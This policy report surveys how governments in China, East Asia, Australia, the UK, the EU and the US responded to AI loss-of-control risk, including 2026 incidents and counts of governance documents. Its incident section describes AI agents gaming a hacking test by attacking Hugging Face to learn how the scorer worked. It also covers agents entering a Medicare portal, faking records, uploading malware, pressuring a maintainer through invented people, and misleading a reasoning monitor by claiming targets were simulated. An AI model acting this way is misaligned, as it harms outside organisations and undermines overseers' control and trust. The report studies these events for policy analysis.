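The proposal for a global organization came with the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, released three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. The introduction lists "controllability" among the plan's aims. The point on safety covers risk assessments, testing, emergency response and research on making AI easier to interpret. It names "misuse and abuse" as things to prevent, but not loss of control. Most of the other points are about infrastructure, data, open-source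 software, industry and help for developing countries. The plan also calls for governments to remove "technology barriers", which would benefit China because the US has cut it off from the best chips.

China's bigger domestic programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, its cabinet, published in August 2025 to spread AI through the whole economy and society. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. CAICT, a state research institute, describes the result in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a flywheel in which innovation and adoption drive each other. It argues that industry can sustain this growth only with a "safety core" built in. British ministers justify safety work in much the same way.

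China has also begun to restrict exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, for now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list takes effect.

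The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers in Malaysia, but not one that lets Malaysian customers use the same model through a website. That distinction fits the stated aim fairly well, because a company can monitor its online customers and cut them off. The exemption for technology that is already public fits it less well, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, as TC260 itself had warned. Protecting Chinese know-how from rivals probably explains the design at least as well as preventing misuse does. China proposed these export restrictions two years after TC260 listed other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk.

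### The talks with Washington

The US and China held one round of official talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials supported new talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which suggests that talks about a shared danger can also be a way to compete.

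In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese state media were positive but vague. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

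Such a channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and broke into hospital computers in Ohio. American officials might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. The channel would work just as well if an agent escaped in California and reached a Chinese bank, though it would not make either accident less likely.

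Xi visited the White House on 24 September and urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the White House then announced that the leaders had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue would cover both the risks and the benefits of AI, and the same understanding included an incident channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

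The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology.

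BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a more hopeful report, though it also says that the US had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. An agreement on guardrails would be the year's most important result, but BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and the claim needs confirmation. Five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described what developers must do before releasing a system as a topic for future talks. The firm results of the year's diplomacy were an agreement to keep talking and plans for an incident channel.

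### Does China mean it?

Some observers read these statements as evidence that Chinese officials and scientists really worry about losing control of AI. Others see them as a way for China to look responsible while the US rejects global rules.

The best evidence of real concern is how TC260 released its second framework. Sheehan and Singer note that it came out during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than a week later at the UN General Assembly, which would have offered a much larger foreign audience. Experts from leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped to develop the framework, and some of them then explained it to Chinese readers. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Officials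 also have a selfish reason for concern, since an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control.

Some evidence also supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 published both versions in English, and said that it had written the first partly to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. At the launch of the 2025 action plan, Chinese representatives offered the world more "Chinese solutions", according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. Xi could appeal to Trump without committing China to any particular restriction. The state has been strict about content for years, but has not placed a comparable duty on developers to prevent loss of control.

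These readings conflict less than they seem to, because different people wrote the texts for different readers. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, and the details of its release support this. The action plan and Xi's remarks to Trump look more like diplomacy. Experts' concern can also be real without determining policy. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The AI Plus targets are also much more precise than anything TC260 has written about circuit breakers.

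### South Korea, Singapore and Japan

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after co-hosting the Seoul summit. The science ministry assigned it to study risks from AI's technical limits, human misuse and potential loss of control. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. The act also requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor for safety incidents. This duty refers to risk in general, so officials have to decide how far it covers loss of control. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

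Singapore has no frontier developer to rival those in the US or China, and has made itself a meeting place for researchers from both. Its government supported the Singapore Consensus, whose first version came out in May 2025 with contributors from American and Chinese institutions. The Consensus divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. To address loss of control, it calls for better ways to measure whether a model could undermine human oversight and whether it tends to try, and for new methods of monitoring and stopping very powerful systems that might resist. In January 2026 the government published guidance on AI agents, which advises organizations to limit what agents can access and to make specific people accountable for them. Neither the guidance nor the Consensus creates legal duties.

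Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, a few months after the UK and the US. The institute's guide to evaluating AI systems lists ten subjects, including toxic output, disinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. Loss of control isn't among them, though work on unintended uses and robustness may partly cover it. Competition is more prominent in national policy. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Under the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the act sets no penalties.

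### China and South Korea on the five levels

| Level | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Named | In TC260's frameworks and Xi's speeches | In the institute's mandate |
| Assigned | To TC260 for guidance and CnAISDA for exchanges abroad | To the AI Safety Institute |
| Funded | Indirectly, through state-backed laboratories and universities | Through the institute, along with other risks |
| Required | Nothing specific to loss of control | General risk management for the largest models |
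| Enforced | No known case | No fines until at least January 2027 |

South Korea scores higher on the fourth level, but a similar duty in China would affect far more of the world's AI. Chinese companies make the best open models, which people in other countries download and run on their own computers. If China required those companies to test each model for loss of control before publishing it, users abroad would benefit even if their own governments did nothing. China already has a standards body and a powerful regulator that could write and apply such a rule.

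## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what governments do?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' computer systems without being asked to. Governments responded with investigations, a lawsuit and plans for new rules, but by early December none of these had imposed a new legal duty on an AI developer. Officials mostly used existing powers and treated the break-ins largely as cybersecurity failures.

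### What the agents did, and why

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | September | Access to public and non-public files |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Access to five customer datasets |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems, in four incidents | January onwards | 30 July and 9 September | Malicious software on 15 systems; user data copied and records deleted |
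| Agents in a UK government test target real people | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | None found |

The attack on Hugging Face involved the most agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, study what had gone wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to message one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

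The agents wanted to pass the test. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours the group had worked out how to generate the codes, but it believed that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its code. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that this was outside their task. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Greenblatt added in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

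Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably better. They wrote much less about harm and blame because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's safeguards. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

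Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own models. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded instead that the models were misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and used a password leaked from one of the computers that installed it to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Anthropic has an interest in judging its own models mildly, though its second verdict was harsher than its first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

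The British case is unusual because the government itself was running the agents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

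The institute's researchers later examined why the model had behaved this way in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic.

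Less is public about why the Medicare agent acted as it did. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

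The investigators found that the agents went too far in trying to finish a task, rather than pursuing plans of their own. This is still misalignment, but the loss of control was limited. Most of the cases fit what Stix and colleagues call deviation, the mildest of their three degrees of loss of control. The British institute stopped its agents within an hour of discovering the problem, although the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

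Cotra nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one people get. The attack is worth taking seriously because the agents together did something none of them could have done alone, and more capable agents that behave the same way could do much more damage.

### A second alarm, about speed

METR raised a different concern on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

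At that pace, developers make what used to be a year's progress in six months. If a law takes effect 18 months after it passes, as most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would, models could by then have advanced as much as they would have in three years at the earlier rate. The estimate also matters for loss of control, because if AI systems do more of the research, people have less time to notice a misaligned model before it helps build the next one.

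METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the estimate was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. A government that relied on companies' public reports would have learned about the acceleration late.

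### What governments did

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| August | US state attorneys general demand transparency from OpenAI | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | None |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Binding, under existing law |
| October | The UK proposes an amendment to its cyber security bill | None until Parliament passes it |
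| October and November | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding, under existing law |
| 10 November | Australia accepts 18 recommendations and announces a regulator | None yet |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A court could issue binding orders |

**Australia** has planned the most new law in direct response to an incident. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered the Medicare portal but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The government ordered a rapid review in September.

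The result was the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and says regulation should create incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. It also recommends that Australia keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research there, "to maximise leverage" over them. Australian officials, like British ministers, are trying to both regulate and attract these companies.

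The Australian government accepted in full a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so it has promised only to consider the idea. Headlines such as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) made the plan sound firmer than it is. The review created no new duty and set no date for one (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). The planned regulator would be able to penalize frontier companies that want to operate in Australia (EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that new AI laws would start in 2027.

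If Australia requires reports of "misaligned behaviour", as the recommendation suggests, the rule could apply to an agent that deceives its developer without breaking into anything. Such a rule would be broader than the reporting rules in the EU and California.

**California** has gone furthest in enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a community. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance rules rather than SB 53, its frontier AI law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

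Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Görgen cites supporting evidence from the New York Times, which reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

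The fines would probably matter less than a court order. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a different way of counting might produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could in effect impose a safety duty on OpenAI alone that no legislature has enacted.

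The EU and the UK have so far done little beyond the Commission's questions and the proposed amendment. Britain's AI Security Institute changed its own practice much faster. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These measures reduce the risk from the government's own experiments but place no obligation on companies.

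### Which responses did the incidents cause?

Governments can respond only to incidents they know about, so when an incident was disclosed matters more than when it happened. The Medicare breach happened in June but could not have influenced Australian policy before September. It also had no effect on the cyber security order that Trump signed on 2 June, before almost all the disclosures.

The main laws on loss of control are older still. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. Lawmakers and their advisers wrote both in response to what they thought AI systems might do, so the incidents cannot explain them. The incidents do help explain how officials have since used existing powers. The EU had set the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers two years in advance, but the incidents gave the Commission reason to question these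 two companies about break-ins.

The link between the incidents and government action is clear in Australia and in the California lawsuit. The Australian government ordered its review because of the Medicare breach, and Bonta's complaint centers on Hugging Face.

The incidents plausibly explain one clause of the White House Accord, in which the signatories agreed that companies should prevent their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Neither Trump's AI Action Plan nor his June order had anything similar. Three days before the accord, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Görgen. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

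The administration had favoured self-regulation since early 2025 and kept to that approach after agents entered its own agencies' websites, so the incidents do not explain why the Accord is voluntary.

METR's estimate came too late to have prompted most of the American proposals on recursive self-improvement. California's report recommending a cap came 13 days after the estimate, but it resulted from an order the governor had signed in September. The estimate may have strengthened the case for such proposals or affected their final wording.

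### Why officials treated misalignment as hacking

Each incident resulted in a system intrusion that looked like an ordinary cyberattack, and governments already have agencies, procedures and laws for those. A health department technician has to fix the same vulnerability whether a criminal or an AI agent acting in error exploited it.

The case for this approach is reasonable. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that long-established security practice still decides what happens. Anthropic agrees in part. It believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. TechSpot quotes it as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security" while conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

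But Anthropic also argues that a model should behave well when the other layers of protection fail. The British institute drew a similar lesson, warning that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models.

The Australian review found a problem with handling such cases as cyberattacks, because the government's procedures were well designed for malicious activity but not for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. An incident team that asks only which files the agent opened and how to keep it out can close the case without learning why a developer's agent was there or whether the developer's other agents do the same.

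The law has a similar difficulty, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended the intrusion or knew about it, and in these cases there may be no such person. Australia is therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such a law, prosecutors could argue that OpenAI had not done enough to stop its agent from entering the portal, without having to prove that anyone at the company wanted it to.

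The incidents also blur the line between countermeasures for misuse and misalignment, because a safeguard against malicious people would have worked better on a misaligned model than one designed for misaligned models. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked its three main incidents if they had been switched on. A newer kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

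This would not hold for every kind of misalignment. The filters are designed to detect hacking and would probably miss an agent that quietly falsified the results of a drug trial. An agency that counts break-ins would also miss the attempts by some agents at OpenAI to disguise their own records, and the small-scale faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

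Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is, and that test still works here. The testers wanted the agents to hack a practice target, but the agents chose to attack real ones.

### Attacks by people also rose

Officials dealing with these incidents also faced more cyberattacks by people using AI. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

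Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Investigators suspect that AI was used in many of the cases, but the total includes breaches that did not involve it. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

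Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, called the threat from AI "unprecedented" in October. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, up 80 percent (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026)). That count does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others, and much of the year it covers came before the autumn.

Officials have strong reason to focus on these attacks. The attacks have many victims, while the known incidents with misaligned agents did limited damage. Governments also began to worry about the attacks earlier. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, called for urgent action on AI-enabled attacks in June, before the public knew about any of the break-ins by agents (iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*).

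Some of the work helps with both problems, because a patched server is harder for criminals and stray agents to enter. But patching doesn't make a developer test its next model for recklessness or report what its agents did. Both problems often require the same specialists. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate issued its October warning about foreign hackers while it was helping to review how an American company's agent had got into the Medicare portal.

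## What do counts of documents, money and staff show?

Counting every document in an archive avoids the bias of picking out laws and speeches that make loss of control look like a leading concern of governments, or a neglected one. The most detailed count so far covers US federal documents. They mention race dynamics most often, and misuse about three times as often as misalignment. Budgets and staff numbers reveal less about particular risks, because governments seldom say which risk they are paying to address.

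### Breadth and depth in 684 documents

Hung and colleagues took their documents from AGORA, CSET's governance archive. They kept 684 that federal authorities had issued or proposed, and whose last major event, such as a bill's introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each document on 24 risks, with 1 for no mention of the risk, 2 for a brief mention and 3 ("good coverage") for clear measures against it.

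| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth (share of all 684) | Documents with good coverage | Depth (share of mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25% |

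Breadth measures how often documents mention a risk, and depth measures how often those documents go on to address it. The two can rank risks differently. More than a third of the documents mention competitive dynamics, but 210 of those 251 documents give them only a few sentences. Fewer than half as many mention cyberattacks and weapons, yet more documents set out measures against these than against competitive dynamics. Misalignment ranks last of the three on both measures. Ten documents in six years dealt with it in any detail, and it came up exactly as often as AI's harm to the environment.

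The list has no category for loss of control, so the 38 documents on misalignment are not a full count of those on the subject. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, but also weapons design and hacking, regardless of who uses them. "Loss of human agency" includes people handing important decisions to AI. Together with misalignment, these two categories contain 225 documents, a third of the total, or fewer if some documents fall into more than one category. Many of these probably have little to do with systems escaping control, so 225 is an upper limit on the number about loss of control.

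Much of the archive concerns defence. Hung and colleagues also recorded which of 14 sectors each document covers, and found national security in 415 documents and finance in only 93. Of the 415, 282 describe in some detail how to govern AI in that sector. This focus may explain part of the gap between misuse and misalignment, because foreign adversaries are a more obvious subject than a model's own aims in documents about armed forces and intelligence agencies.

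### A mix-up in the figures for misuse

The study's appendix mistakenly swaps the descriptions of fraud and scams (4.2) and cyberattacks and weapons (4.3), which affects the comparison. Hung and colleagues do not say whether the language model worked from the swapped descriptions.

Two things suggest that the headings are wrong and the descriptions are right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, uses the same list of risks and numbers fraud as 4.3. Hung and colleagues also report that only 20 percent of the documents they list under fraud mention finance, which would be strange unless those documents were really about weapons and hacking.

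If the headings are wrong, cyberattacks and weapons appear in 160 documents instead of 112, with good coverage in 62 instead of 48. They would come up about four times as often as misalignment instead of three times, but the order of the three concerns by breadth would stay the same.

### What the count leaves out

"Competitive dynamics" on this list means competition as a danger, so the count does not measure how much the government wants to win. A document that only promised American dominance in AI should score 1 on this risk, the same as one that never mentioned rivals.

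The model may not have applied the definition so strictly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the classification project behind the study, found that language models tend to count a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. Some of the 210 brief mentions of competitive dynamics could therefore be ordinary remarks about rivalry with China. An older version of the initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model identified another category, "governance failure", too poorly to support any conclusion. That category is the second most common in the newer study, with 267 documents.

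Checks on the model have been limited. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample for an archive that ranges from executive orders to single sections of bills. A larger validation study was still under way when the initiative last described the project. Large differences, such as 38 documents against 112, would probably remain even if the model had made a fair number of errors, but the difference between 48 and 41 documents with good coverage might not.

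The study also gives every document the same weight. One of the 684, a section of a flood-forecasting bill about a research fellowship for hydrologists, mentions AI as a possible research priority and counts as much as a major executive order. Ten documents on misalignment could therefore matter more than 48 on misuse if the ten included the most important ones.

Proposals also count the same as enacted laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, equivalent to about a fifth of the 684. Most of the 147 came from the annual acts that authorize defence spending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* looked for laws that shape how people develop and deploy AI. Between 2023 and 2025 it tracked 27 in 14 states and only one at the federal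 level, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a form of misuse, the publication of sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

In another respect, the count probably understates the government's response to misuse, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that do not address AI directly, such as those against fraud and computer intrusion. Few such laws apply to misalignment, so the gap in legal coverage between the two concerns is likely to be wider than the gap in document counts.

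### No answer on the trend

Hung and colleagues combine documents from six years that include parts of three presidential terms, so their total would be the same whether attention to misalignment rose under Biden and then fell under Trump, or fell and then rose. Their documents also predate the June 2026 order on cyber security, that summer's disclosures about AI agents, the White House Accord and that autumn's bills in Congress.

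The MIT AI Risk Initiative's broader map includes more than 1,000 documents in a slightly later snapshot, from 23 March 2026. Its suggested breakdowns are by jurisdiction, issuing authority and legislative status, not by year. Most of the documents are American, so the map can't serve as a world average. It shows much the same pattern as the federal study, with security, privacy and reliability near the top and risks from groups of interacting AI agents near the bottom. Hundreds of AI agents working together broke into Hugging Face four months after that snapshot.

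A count by year would be easy to produce from dated documents and would reveal a change in priorities better than any total. It would need to separate new laws from proposals, since a surge of bills that never leave committee is a sign that some legislators are worried but not that the government has made a decision.

### How experts rate the same risks

Readers can use the expert survey to judge whether 38 documents is a small number for this kind of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

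Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. They did this once assuming no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective steps.

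| Risk | Federal documents | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 38 | About 17% | 9% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 (or 160) | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 17% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 18% | 11% |

Experts rated a catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons only slightly more likely than one from misalignment, but federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons about three times as often as misalignment. The experts gave competitive dynamics nearly the same rating as misalignment, but competitive dynamics appear in more than six times as many documents. By the experts' ratings, misalignment and the concentration of power get too little attention. Only one of the 684 documents covers the concentration of power well.

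The percentages are hard to believe as forecasts. Forecasting tournaments cited in the survey have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for catastrophes by 2030, though they used a much stricter definition that required around 800 million deaths. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues.

Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the comparison between risks is biased if people who study misalignment are more alarmed about their subject than people who study weapons are about theirs. A general tendency towards alarm would matter less, because it would raise all the ratings together. Experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Some doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, while others thought researchers had already produced good evidence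 that AI systems deceive.

The experts gave their views in late 2025, but the documents go back to 2020, when few officials had heard of misalignment, so some of the gap may reflect how recent the concern is. A government also has no reason to write documents in proportion to danger. It might need one good law on misalignment and thirty on fraud, because fraud affects banks, telephone companies, courts and pension funds in different ways.

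The experts in the survey gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility for addressing nearly all 24 risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose models. Only 12 of the experts who named their type of employer worked for a government, so the survey mostly reflects views from outside government.

### A scoring that puts alignment first

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored far fewer texts and reached what looks like the opposite result. The 21 prominent texts included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' safety policies. Each text scored 0 for a risk it did not address, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. "Alignment & Control" had the highest average of eight categories, at 1.04. "Security & Conflict" averaged 0.73, and the average over all the risks was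 0.64.

These averages include company policies, which raise them but are not evidence of what governments think. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies scored 2.3 in both alignment and security, the highest scores in the comparison. Without those two, alignment still averages higher than security, at about 0.91 compared with about 0.56. The EU AI Act also scored higher on alignment (1.3) than on security (0.5).

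The choice of texts probably explains more. Franklin picked instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, where loss of control is most likely to come up, while Hung and colleagues included everything, including the hydrologists' fellowship. Both results can be right if governments discuss loss of control in a few important texts but seldom in the many routine ones.

Franklin's alignment category is also broad. To explain why it scored highest, Franklin points to tools that AI companies already use, such as safety evaluations and published descriptions of models. Some more specific protections had almost no coverage in any of the 21 texts, including monitoring for deceptive alignment (in which a model behaves well only to hide different aims) and plans for international coordination in an AI crisis.

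Even a high rank in this comparison reflects little coverage, since an average score of 1.04 is barely more than a mention. When Franklin grouped the scores by instrument and category, 58 percent were zero and only 2 percent reached 3. Nearly all of those scores of 3 were for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Franklin concludes that governance follows "institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude", meaning that officials write rules for which they already have the tools. This also fits the federal documents, which mention security and privacy far more often than misalignment. The scores are one person's judgments, but Franklin published the excerpts and reasons behind them.

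### Was loss of control a "focal point" for legislators?

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025) states that loss of control "has rapidly become a focal point for legislators, regulators, and industry leaders". Its evidence for the claim about governments is one state law (California's SB 53), one bill that had not passed (from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) and one voluntary code (the EU's Code of Practice), all from the preceding five months.

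Loss of control was marginal in federal documents as a whole, coming up in 38 of 684. That seems to contradict Apollo's claim that the subject was a focal point, but the count covers six years, while Apollo was describing a recent change. Attention could still have begun to grow by late 2025. The count also could have included only one of Apollo's three examples, the Senate bill, because the other two are not federal documents.

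The claim was still too strong when Apollo made it. "Focal point" implies that many legislators concentrate on the subject, and two senators and one state's lawmakers are too few to show that. In the full report that the page introduces, Stix and colleagues use the milder phrase "a topic of increased attention for policymakers", which their evidence supports. Apollo evaluates models for signs of scheming, so it has an interest in the subject being seen as important, though it quoted its three sources accurately.

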